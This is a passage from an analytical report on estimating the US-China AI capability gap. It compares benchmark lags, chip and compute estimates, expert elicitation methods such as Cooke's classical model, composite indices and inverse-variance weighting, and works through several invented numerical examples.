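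A dollar also buys less computing power in China, where smuggled Nvidia chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. This is another reason not to convert a funding gap directly into a capability gap in months. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) compares the two countries' funding, talent and computing power at length, but bases its estimate of a three-to-six-month gap on model ratings and expert assessments.

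Revenue shows who can keep paying for chips but is a poor guide to current capability. In Stanford HAI's data, Anthropic's annualised revenue is $19 billion, about 360 times Z.ai's $53 million. Yet UK AISI put a Z.ai model only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Revenue ratios also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* shows the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rising from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

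Chip counts are more relevant to training than investment figures are, but the counts for China are incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds. Epoch AI's estimate of China's ownership share, just over 5%, leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Half of the estimate starts from indictments and press investigations and adjusts for undetected cases. The other half multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000, or about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic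 supply of about 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, or 9% of the chips sold worldwide. Counting them reduces the lead of the five US companies from almost 14 to 1 to about 8 to 1, or to 5 to 1 at the top of the interval.

Chip quality introduces an error in the other direction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of an H100. But Chinese chips may fall further short of their peak speed than H100s do, because Chinese chips' software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A count in H100-equivalents would then make the gap look too small.

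Data-centre power is easier to estimate from outside, partly because satellite images show the cooling equipment. But the same power can support very different amounts of computing. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI had about 1.7 million on 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, or almost 900 per megawatt. Comparing only megawatts would therefore make Horinger's computing capacity, relative to OpenAI's, look nearly double what it is.

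Most of these measures do not show how much computing power goes to research. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower but uses half of them to serve customers, while the follower uses a fifth of its own. The leader then has only about six times as much computing power for research. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates research computing from other costs, but only for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

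### Turning a ratio into time

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year and is now R times the follower's. The leader had the follower's present amount t years ago, where gᵗ = R, so

lag = ln(R) / ln(g).

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute is ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.4 years, or 17 months, behind in compute. At fourfold growth, the lag is 20 months.

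Converting a ratio into a time lag requires the growth rate of the same quantity. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so a sevenfold difference in chips corresponds to a lag of about 1.8 years. US private investment grew by a factor of 2.6, so the 23-fold difference in investment corresponds to a lag of 3.3 years. Both lags are far longer than the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI estimated from benchmarks.

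The estimated lag can also depend on whether a figure covers a whole year or a single date. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, which puts Anthropic nine to ten months behind. But at the end of 2025, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI's 1.9, according to an internal OpenAI memo that Epoch AI cites. OpenAI's capacity had also been tripling each year, so the lag by capacity is only a little over three months. Anthropic may have increased its spending sharply towards the end of the year, which would explain why the annual bill makes it look further behind. The shorter lag is closer to Anthropic's lag of one to three months on the ECI in the spring of 2026.

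### DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3

Epoch AI's table of model scores from late 2025 shows how badly the formula can fail for individual models:

| Model | Date in 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | 24 March | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
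| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 29 April | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | 25 July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 have almost the same score, although xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula puts DeepSeek 2.8 years behind xAI, yet R1 came out four weeks before Grok 3. The compute figure for Grok 3 is an estimate, but it would have to be many times too high for the formula to fit the release dates.

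Grok 3 is an extreme case, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about three points higher than Grok 3 with less than a tenth of the compute, so Grok 3's comparison with R1 probably reflects xAI's inefficiency as much as DeepSeek's efficiency. R1 used an eighth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute and scored 2.3 points lower. The model with more compute did score higher in that pair, but the formula gives a lag of 16 months, while 2.3 points is only about two months of progress at 14 ECI points a year.

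Reasoning training explains part of R1's result, because the tested version of Grok 3 was not a reasoning model. But DeepSeek-V3 was not a reasoning model either, and it came within 2.2 points of Grok 3 with about a hundredth of the compute.

The two versions of Qwen3-235B show how much a developer can improve a model after its initial training. Alibaba raised the score by 5.9 points in three months, equal to about five months of frontier progress, while Epoch AI's figure for training compute stayed the same. Either the later training needed little compute or the figure leaves it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that improvements increasingly come from such later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, though more compute in the initial training still helps. Training compute is therefore still relevant, but it accounts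 for less of the difference between two models than it once did.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model distilled from a stronger one benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model, but its own total does not include that compute. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when estimating how fast methods improve.

### How fast methods improve

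Ho and colleagues describe the relationship between compute and capability as

C = k ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The parameter k measures how much capability rises when compute is multiplied, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same methods and data, so differences between them should come from compute. The average k was 0.168.

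They then estimated that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the estimates from the three families range from 4 to 20, and their 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that better methods saved no compute, while a factor of 50 would mean that developers could match a year-old model with 2% of its compute. When Ho and colleagues used the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was about nine, with a range from 3 to 40. For all these estimates, they assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but they did not have enough data to test this.

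These results explain why the simple formula tends to give such long lags. It treats all of the leader's progress as the result of more compute, although better methods contributed as well. If two developers use equally good methods, the capability gap that results from a compute ratio R is k ln(R). Dividing it by the leader's yearly gain in capability, r, gives

lag = k ln(R) / r.

Ho and colleagues found that r was about 0.55 of their capability units a year. A tenfold shortfall in compute then corresponds to a lag of 0.168 × 2.30 / 0.55 = 0.70 years, or about eight months instead of 17. The lowest and highest values of k from the Llama families give lags of six and ten months.

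For the sevenfold difference in chips between the United States and China, the corrected formula gives a gap of about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average from benchmarks. The exact match is partly luck, because the value of k comes from only 12 models, a country's stock of chips is not the same as the training compute of its best model, and Chinese methods may be better or worse than US ones. Even with the correction, the formula is unreliable for individual comparisons. It would still put DeepSeek 16 months behind xAI, based on R1 and Grok 3. It is more useful as a rough check on a national estimate.

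Missing data limit both formulas. Epoch AI's table gives no training compute for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, and Epoch AI warns that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. An analyst comparing current frontier models has to use chips, power or spending instead.

### What a shortage of compute still limits

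Someone who trusts compute figures more than benchmarks could reply that a benchmark score measures only what one copy of a model can do. The number of copies a developer can run at once depends on its chips. If two developers have equally good models that need the same hardware, the one with ten times the chips can serve ten times as many customers or run ten times as many automated researchers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is almost as many as the estimated total for China, including smuggled chips, and several Chinese developers share that total. A lag in months doesn't measure this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about large-scale AI work.

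Compute also limits how many ideas a developer can test. The compute used to train a model does not include the failed experiments that came before it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore treats developers' total research compute as crucial to progress, alongside the size of the largest training runs. However, its estimates have so far covered only US developers, so they cannot yet show the size of the difference with China.

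A shortage of compute for experiments probably hurts a leader more than a follower, because a follower can concentrate on ideas that have already worked. This could explain how Chinese developers stay within several months of the frontier with about a seventh of the chips, and why they have not overtaken it. If US developers became much better at keeping their methods secret, Chinese developers would have to run more of the experiments themselves, and the capability gap could widen even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

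## Using expert judgement as evidence

Benchmark scores and chip counts leave out much of what determines a capability gap. They do not cover unreleased models, and they are poor evidence of how good a developer's researchers are, how reliably its models work outside tests, or what governments will do next. Experts may know something about all of these, but they also read the leaderboards, so an analyst has to check whether an expert's estimate adds information or repeats a published figure.

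### What experts can add

Research talent is hard to measure from outside. According to data cited by Recorded Future, Tsinghua University had 643 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024, and Peking University had 458, the most of any Chinese institutions. Paper counts do not show whether the researchers could build a frontier model without following other developers. Recorded Future's analysts judged that the supply of talent still favoured the United States, but that this advantage mattered less and less.

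People who use a model for real work may also notice weaknesses that tests miss. A few hours after Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability. DeepSeek put V4 Pro three to six months behind the frontier, but ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said it felt further behind. An impression like this is hard to check, but about a week later CAISI's tests supported it with an estimate of eight months.

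Future lags also depend on policy. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, expects the Chinese government to become worried at some point about what open-weight models can do. If the government stopped companies from publishing weights, the open-weight lag would grow. Past scores don't help predict whether this will happen.

### Figures from developers and analysts

The statements in the table come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from Recorded Future, from two fellows quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), and from the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

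| Date | Speaker | US lead in months | What the speaker could see | What the speaker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3 to 6 | Elo ratings, other benchmarks, expert opinions | Sells threat intelligence, so a close race helps |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 | Public benchmarks and its own internal tests | A small gap attracts users |
| April 2026 | Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt, Council on Foreign Relations | about 7 | Published estimates and DeepSeek's report | A lead that is holding but under threat supports the measures they propose |
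| Summer 2026 | Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | 6 to 9 | Anthropic's own models and attempts to distill them | A large gap attracts customers, a small one makes restrictions on China look urgent |
| Summer 2026 | Sasha Baker, OpenAI | about 6 | OpenAI's own models and attempts to distill them | The same as for Anthropic |

DeepSeek's estimate of a three to six month lag applies to reasoning, though people often quote it as an overall lag. On standard reasoning tests, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 was then 4.4 months old and GPT-5.4 was 1.6 months old, so comparing V4 Pro with these two models would put the lag between 1.6 and 4.4 months, a lower range than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's staff may also have considered other results, such as their internal tests of agentic work, where V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only approached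 Opus 4.5, which was about five months old.

A company that admits to being behind is more believable than one that claims to have caught up. But it can still understate the gap, and CAISI's estimate of eight months is outside the range DeepSeek gave.

Chhabra added that without distillation the US lead would probably be closer to 18 months. This figure deserves less trust than his estimate of six to nine months, because Anthropic can see attempts to copy its own models but has to guess how good Chinese models would have been without distillation. ChinaTalk estimated 13 to 14 months in answer to almost the same question. The 18-month figure also fits Anthropic's policy aims, since it makes a ban on distillation look very effective. Anthropic has written that the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI is among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. Baker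 shares the concern about distillation, but she said that Chinese developers would have very capable models even without it, and that each US company can see only what happens on its own platform.

Chhabra also said that Anthropic's view had been consistent as new Chinese models came out. The gap may have been stable, but an estimate that stays the same whatever is released contains little information about any particular model.

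McGuire and Brandt both cited existing estimates of about seven months rather than calculating their own. Seven months is also the average that Epoch AI published. McGuire called DeepSeek's three to six months broadly consistent with seven, although seven is outside that range. He added his own suggestion that the gap might be widening because US companies use AI to speed up development of their next models. He gave no measurement of this, so it is best treated as a hypothesis about the forward-looking lag.

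Insiders at Chinese developers more often talk about resources. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said US developers have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Lin knows how much computing power Alibaba has but must estimate how much its rivals have, and a developer that wants more chips has a reason to emphasise the shortage.

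### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Few surveys include direct questions about the lag. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The highlights of the surveys from late 2025 and spring 2026 include forecasts of benchmark scores, data centres and company valuations, but not of the gap between the United States and China.

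Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report a survey of foreign-policy experts that comes a little closer. Of the respondents, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. The experts disagree about whether followers will catch up, and the answers cannot be converted into a gap in months.

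Forecasting platforms have asked more direct questions. Metaculus participants predicted how long a Chinese developer would take to match a Western one in training compute (*How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model*, 2023). When the question closed to new predictions in January 2025, the median was 11.6 months, with a 50% interval from 6.6 to 16.1. Only 14 people took part, and a lag in compute can be much longer than a lag in capability.

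In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, estimated when an open-source model would have the capabilities of Mythos. Their average estimate was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. In another forecast, they gave a 73% chance of a Chinese model with an ECI of at least 160 by March 2027. A reader commenting on Sentinel's blog asked whether the forecasters had changed their minds or used a lower threshold. It is impossible to tell without a definition of "Mythos-level", and the two forecasts also cover different groups of models.

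The ECI forecast is the more useful one because it can be converted into a lag. A US model first reached 160 in April or June 2026, depending on the edition of the index. Sentinel's forecasters gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach that score by March 2027, which implies a 73% chance that the lag would be at most 11 months using the April date, or nine using the June date.

Questions on other platforms concern rank. In October 2024, participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 24% chance that a Chinese model would rank in the top three on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) within 12 months. Rank doesn't measure the size of the gap, since a Chinese model in third place could trail the leader by two weeks or by eight months.

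The wording of a forecasting question can change what the forecast means. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027* (2024) opened in January 2024 and resolved as "yes" five weeks later. Yet by Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, so Metaculus and Epoch AI must define "frontier" differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem when it asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. It changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If every panellist were sure that exactly 23% would choose the rapid scenario, the average would be 23% even though none of them expected a majority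 to choose it.

### How well experts forecast AI progress

Direct forecasts of the gap are rare, so the best available test of the experts is how well they forecast AI progress in general. Their record suggests that they underestimate it. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute had found the same on three earlier benchmarks.

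The error looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a note under the institute's post, the test set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have been about two. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts were wrong, but a difference of about three problems is too small to show how far they misjudged AI progress as a whole.

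A second result supports the same conclusion. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest task, in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. AI had already nearly reached the level that the experts expected by December.

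Forecasts of AI progress can be too high as well as too low, so adding a fixed amount to every forecast would be a mistake. The website AI Digest ran a survey of predictions for 2025. About half of them concerned benchmarks related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Scores on the cyber test Cybench rose faster than the combined forecast. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the most accurate participants, who came 10th and 16th out of 413, did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress. One overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified and the other on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks.

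Underestimating progress does not bias a backward-looking lag if experts work it out from existing models. But if they underestimate the follower's pace, their forward-looking lag will be too long. If they also underestimate the leader's pace, they will expect too small a future score gap, so the two errors can partly hide each other.

### Asking experts properly

A good elicitation starts with a question that has only one correct answer. An analyst could ask, "On 31 March 2027, how many months will have passed since a US model first reached the ECI of the best Chinese model then available?" rather than "How far behind is China?" The analyst also has to specify which edition of the index to use and whether to include restricted models. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) is precise enough, although it concerns rank rather than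 a gap in months. The organisers specified in advance the leaderboard, the date, the approximate time of day and a rule for breaking ties.

Each expert should first answer alone and in writing. If a well-known expert speaks first, the others tend to move towards that person's figure, and the analyst can no longer tell how much they really disagreed.

Experts should give quantiles instead of a single number. A 5% quantile of three months means the expert sees a 5% chance that the lag is shorter than three months. The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles give a central estimate and a 90% interval. Asking for the two extremes before the middle helps, because people who start with a best guess often set the extremes too close to it.

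Next, a moderator shows the experts the anonymous answers and asks for the reasons behind them. The moderator should draw out differences in evidence and definitions without pressing for agreement. If one expert says four months and another says eight, they may find that one was thinking of reasoning tests and the other of cyberattacks. Everyone then revises their answers in private, and the analyst pools the revised answers. The analyst should also keep the first set, because if the answers converged without anyone offering new evidence, the first set is probably a better guide to the uncertainty.

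### Weighting experts by their record

The simplest way to pool the answers is to give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they do on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The experts give quantiles for the seed questions, as they do for the real question.

The method scores two things. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall where they should. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of them fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between that and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above it. If p stands for these expected shares, s for the actual shares and N for the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

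2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and looks the result up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

The information score measures how narrow the expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over the whole plausible range. Without it, an expert could do well by always giving very wide intervals. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

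Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. For the first expert, two of the true answers fall below the 5% quantile, eight and nine fall in the two middle groups, and one falls above the 95% quantile, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert's intervals are too narrow, so the counts are four, six, six and four, and the calibration score is about 0.006. Even if the second expert's information score, which rewards narrow intervals, is twice as high, the first expert gets almost 99% of the total weight.

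The evidence for this weighting is favourable but disputed. A fair test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and check them on the others. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), and the performance weights beat equal weights in most of them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen ran a similar test on a smaller set of earlier studies and found no clear advantage.

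Chance is a serious problem when there are few seed questions. The scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative, luck alone will give one of them more than three times the other's weight about a third of the time.

Suitable seed questions are also hard to find. Experts on AI models have usually seen past scores, so asking about those scores tests memory. The analyst could instead ask experts to predict the ECI of the next few models from named Chinese and US developers, and wait for the results. General forecasting records, such as the AI Digest rankings, are less suitable because someone who predicts US progress well may know little about Chinese developers. With fewer than about ten good seed questions, it is probably better to weight the experts equally, perhaps after leaving out anyone whose intervals miss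 most of the answers.

### Two ways to average

Equal weights still leave a choice of what to average. Suppose three experts estimate the current lag. Each has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a 90% interval four months wide, but they disagree about where its centre is:

| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Chance of a lag under 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 79% |
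| Expert B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5% |
| Expert C | 8 | 10 | 12 | under 0.1% |
| Average of quantiles | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5% |
| Average of probabilities | 2.7 | 7 | 11.3 | 28% |

The analyst averages the quantiles by taking the mean of each column. For example, the 5% quantiles 2, 5 and 8 average to 5. The result is identical to Expert B's distribution, so it does not show that A and C disagreed with B.

To average the probabilities, the analyst picks a lag, such as five months, and averages the probabilities the three experts assign to the true lag being shorter. The new 5% quantile is the lag at which this average equals 5%. The 90% interval is now 8.5 months wide, more than twice as wide as before, because the variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their central estimates. Both methods give the same mean, so the difference is easy to miss if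 the analyst reports only a central estimate.

Averaging probabilities is the safer default for judging a risk. If A has seen evidence that the others have not, a lag under five months is a real possibility, and averaging quantiles gives it almost no probability. Averaging quantiles makes more sense if all three experts looked at the same evidence and differ only through small errors of judgement. If every expert is well calibrated, averaging probabilities gives intervals that are somewhat too wide. But experts' own intervals are often too narrow, so some extra width usually helps. Neither method resolves a disagreement about definitions, which the experts should settle before anyone averages their answers.

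### Experts who share their evidence

Suppose three experts all estimate a gap of seven months. If they all got that figure from the same ECI chart, their agreement is no better evidence than the chart, and any bias in the index affects all three estimates. Neither kind of averaging will widen the interval to allow for an error they share.

For equally accurate experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ, n experts are worth about

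n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts are worth 1.2, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of the AI gap, but McGuire and Brandt's common reliance on earlier estimates suggests that it can be high. An analyst should ask each expert which results they used and which figures they had already read. One person who has tested the models on real work may be worth more than several further readers of the leaderboard. The same overlap matters when an analyst combines expert estimates with benchmark results.

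Published research can mislead a whole group of experts in the same direction. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records of academic papers and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in medicine, law and other applied fields. In the 12,668 papers that allowed a comparison, the best model tested was a median of 10.45 ECI points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test. That gap is about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and it was growing by about four points a year.

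The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated them. If their estimates were too late, they compared the models with a frontier that did not yet exist when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. The researchers who reported dates may also have chosen models more carefully.

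The use of old models matters more because readers cannot easily see which models the researchers used. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. An expert who reads that "AI" fails at a legal task may be reading about a cheap model with its best features turned off. If the expert later sees a new Chinese model succeed at that task, China may seem to have caught up, although the leading US models could have done it months earlier. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests with newer models, so they do not know how many of the published conclusions would change.

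An analyst can reduce this problem by giving all the experts the same evidence before the first round, with the exact model, test date and settings next to every result. Sharing the evidence makes what the experts know overlap even more, so they should also write down any other relevant evidence they have.

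## Combining the three kinds of evidence into one estimate

Benchmarks, resources and expert judgment can produce very different estimates of the same gap. For the United States and China, benchmark lags average about seven months, a simple conversion of chip counts gives almost two years, and senior staff at US developers estimate six to nine months. An analyst who needs one figure can build an index, average the lags statistically or weigh the evidence in prose. Each method can go wrong in a different way, and sometimes it is better not to merge the evidence.

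### Composite indices

A composite index is one number made by rescaling several indicators, weighting them and adding them up. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), sets out ten steps for building one. The builder first decides what the index should measure, then chooses indicators, fills in missing values, checks how strongly the indicators are correlated, puts them on a common scale, and weights and adds them. The remaining steps are to test the result, trace it back to the original data and present it.

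Stanford University's index of national AI activity follows this method. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, compare 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, which include research, the economy and infrastructure. They rescale each indicator with the formula

score = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where x is the country's value and the other two terms are the lowest and highest values of any country. The score for a group is a weighted average of its indicators, and the index is a weighted average of the groups. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17.

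The rescaling already affects the gap, and it can lower a country's score even when the country improves. In 2023 the United States had the most private AI investment, $67.22 billion, and China had $7.76 billion. If the lowest country had almost none, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China about 12. By 2025 Chinese investment had grown 60% to $12.4 billion, but US investment had more than quadrupled, so the same formula would give China about 4.

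The OECD and the JRC describe weights as value judgements, whatever method is used to set them. For Stanford's index, four senior team members each gave the indicators and groups weights from 0 to 10, and the index uses the medians. They gave education and responsible AI less weight because the data covered too few countries, although they considered both important. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* also advises against asking experts to divide points among more than 10 to 12 indicators, and Stanford's group of research indicators alone has 13. Users of the online tool can set their own weights instead.

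An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that, after rescaling, the leader scores 90 on benchmarks, 100 on computing power and 80 in expert ratings, and the follower scores 80, 15 and 70 on the same measures. An arithmetic average multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. A geometric average raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

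| Weights for benchmarks, computing power and experts | Gap with arithmetic average | Gap with geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 35 | 46 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 25 | 34 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 55 | 65 |

The gap ranges from 25 to 65 points, although the evidence is the same in every row. The gap is larger with a geometric average because the follower's very low score for computing power pulls its total down further. The OECD and the JRC recommend recalculating an index with different indicators, weights and formulas and publishing the range of results. Publishing the range here would warn readers not to rely on any single figure in the table.

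With an arithmetic average, a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. If the weights are equal, ten more points for computing power cancel out ten fewer on benchmarks. This makes little sense for a capability gap, since buying chips does not improve the models a developer already has, and the chips may not be in use. Recorded Future cites a March 2025 report that Chinese data centres were using only about 20% of their capacity. A geometric average makes it harder to offset a very low score, but the rescaling gives the lowest country on each indicator a score of zero, which makes that country's whole average zero.

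Overlapping indicators can also distort the weights. An index that counts investment, chips and training compute separately gives resources extra weight, because all three partly measure the same advantage. Stanford's index, for example, has four indicators for research papers and their citations. But correlated indicators may still measure different things. The OECD and the JRC give the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which have a correlation of 0.88. The builder therefore has to consider what the indicators mean, as well as their correlation, before removing one.

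Even a carefully built index has no natural unit. A point on Stanford's index combines dollars, research papers, laws and internet speeds, so nobody can convert the 30-point gap between the United States and China into months or into a difference in what their models can do. Looking up when the United States had China's present score would not help either, because the index is rescaled each year using that year's highest and lowest values.

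The most common mistake is to use an index for something it does not measure. None of Stanford's 42 indicators is a benchmark result. Fattorini and colleagues define AI vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country, and they do not claim to measure capability. Luxembourg is not close to China in building frontier models, but their index of economic competitiveness puts it just behind China, with 26.25 points to China's 27.09, partly because Luxembourg does well on rates such as AI hiring.

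The overall index can even move in the opposite direction from capability. In a later edition, according to LatestLY, the United States scored 78.6 and China 36.95, so the gap had grown from 30 points to 42. But on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by people's votes, the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from 125 rating points in January 2024 to 39 in March 2026.

### A statistical average of lags

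Analysts can avoid the problem of units by converting all inputs to months before combining them. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* calls a gap measured in time a "time distance". For example, women's life expectancy reached 75 years in Sweden in about 1960 and in the United Kingdom in about 1970, so the time distance was ten years. For AI developers, the time distance is the backward-looking lag.

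The statistical method treats each input as a noisy reading of one true lag. Let xᵢ be the lag from input i and sᵢ its standard deviation, which describes how far such readings typically fall from the truth. If the errors are independent, the most precise average gives each input a weight in proportion to 1/sᵢ²:

wᵢ = (1/sᵢ²) / Σ(1/sⱼ²)

combined lag = Σ wᵢxᵢ

standard deviation of the combined lag = 1 / √Σ(1/sⱼ²).

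This is called inverse-variance weighting, because the variance is the square of the standard deviation. An input with half the standard deviation of another gets four times its weight. In the following invented example, the last column assumes that the errors of the experts and the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5:

| Input | Lag in months | Standard deviation | Weight if errors are independent | Weight if experts and benchmarks share errors |
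|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 5 | 1.5 | 76% | 94% |
| Compute | 14 | 6 | 5% | 6% |
| Experts | 7 | 3 | 19% | 0% |
| Combined lag | | | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 5.5 ± 1.5 |

Compute has little influence even though its reading is far from the others, because its standard deviation is so large. Sharing errors removes the experts' influence altogether. For two inputs whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the weight of the second is

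w₂ = (s₁² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂).

For the benchmarks and the experts, s₁ is 1.5 and s₂ is 3. With a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 2.25 − 2.25 = 0. The experts may still know a great deal, but their figure doesn't make the average any more precise. The combined standard deviation rises from 1.3 to 1.5 because the analyst now has less independent evidence than it seemed. (With more inputs, the analyst puts the variances and covariances in a matrix and inverts it. Each input's weight is proportional to the sum of its row.)

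At a stronger correlation of 0.7, the benchmarks and experts alone give a combined lag of 4.6 months, which is below both of their readings because the experts' weight is −18%. If experts repeat the benchmarks' errors and exaggerate them, a higher figure from the experts suggests that the benchmark figure is also too high. The negative weight is mathematically correct, but relying on it requires knowing the correlation far more accurately than anyone does. An analyst who gets a negative weight should probably set it to zero.

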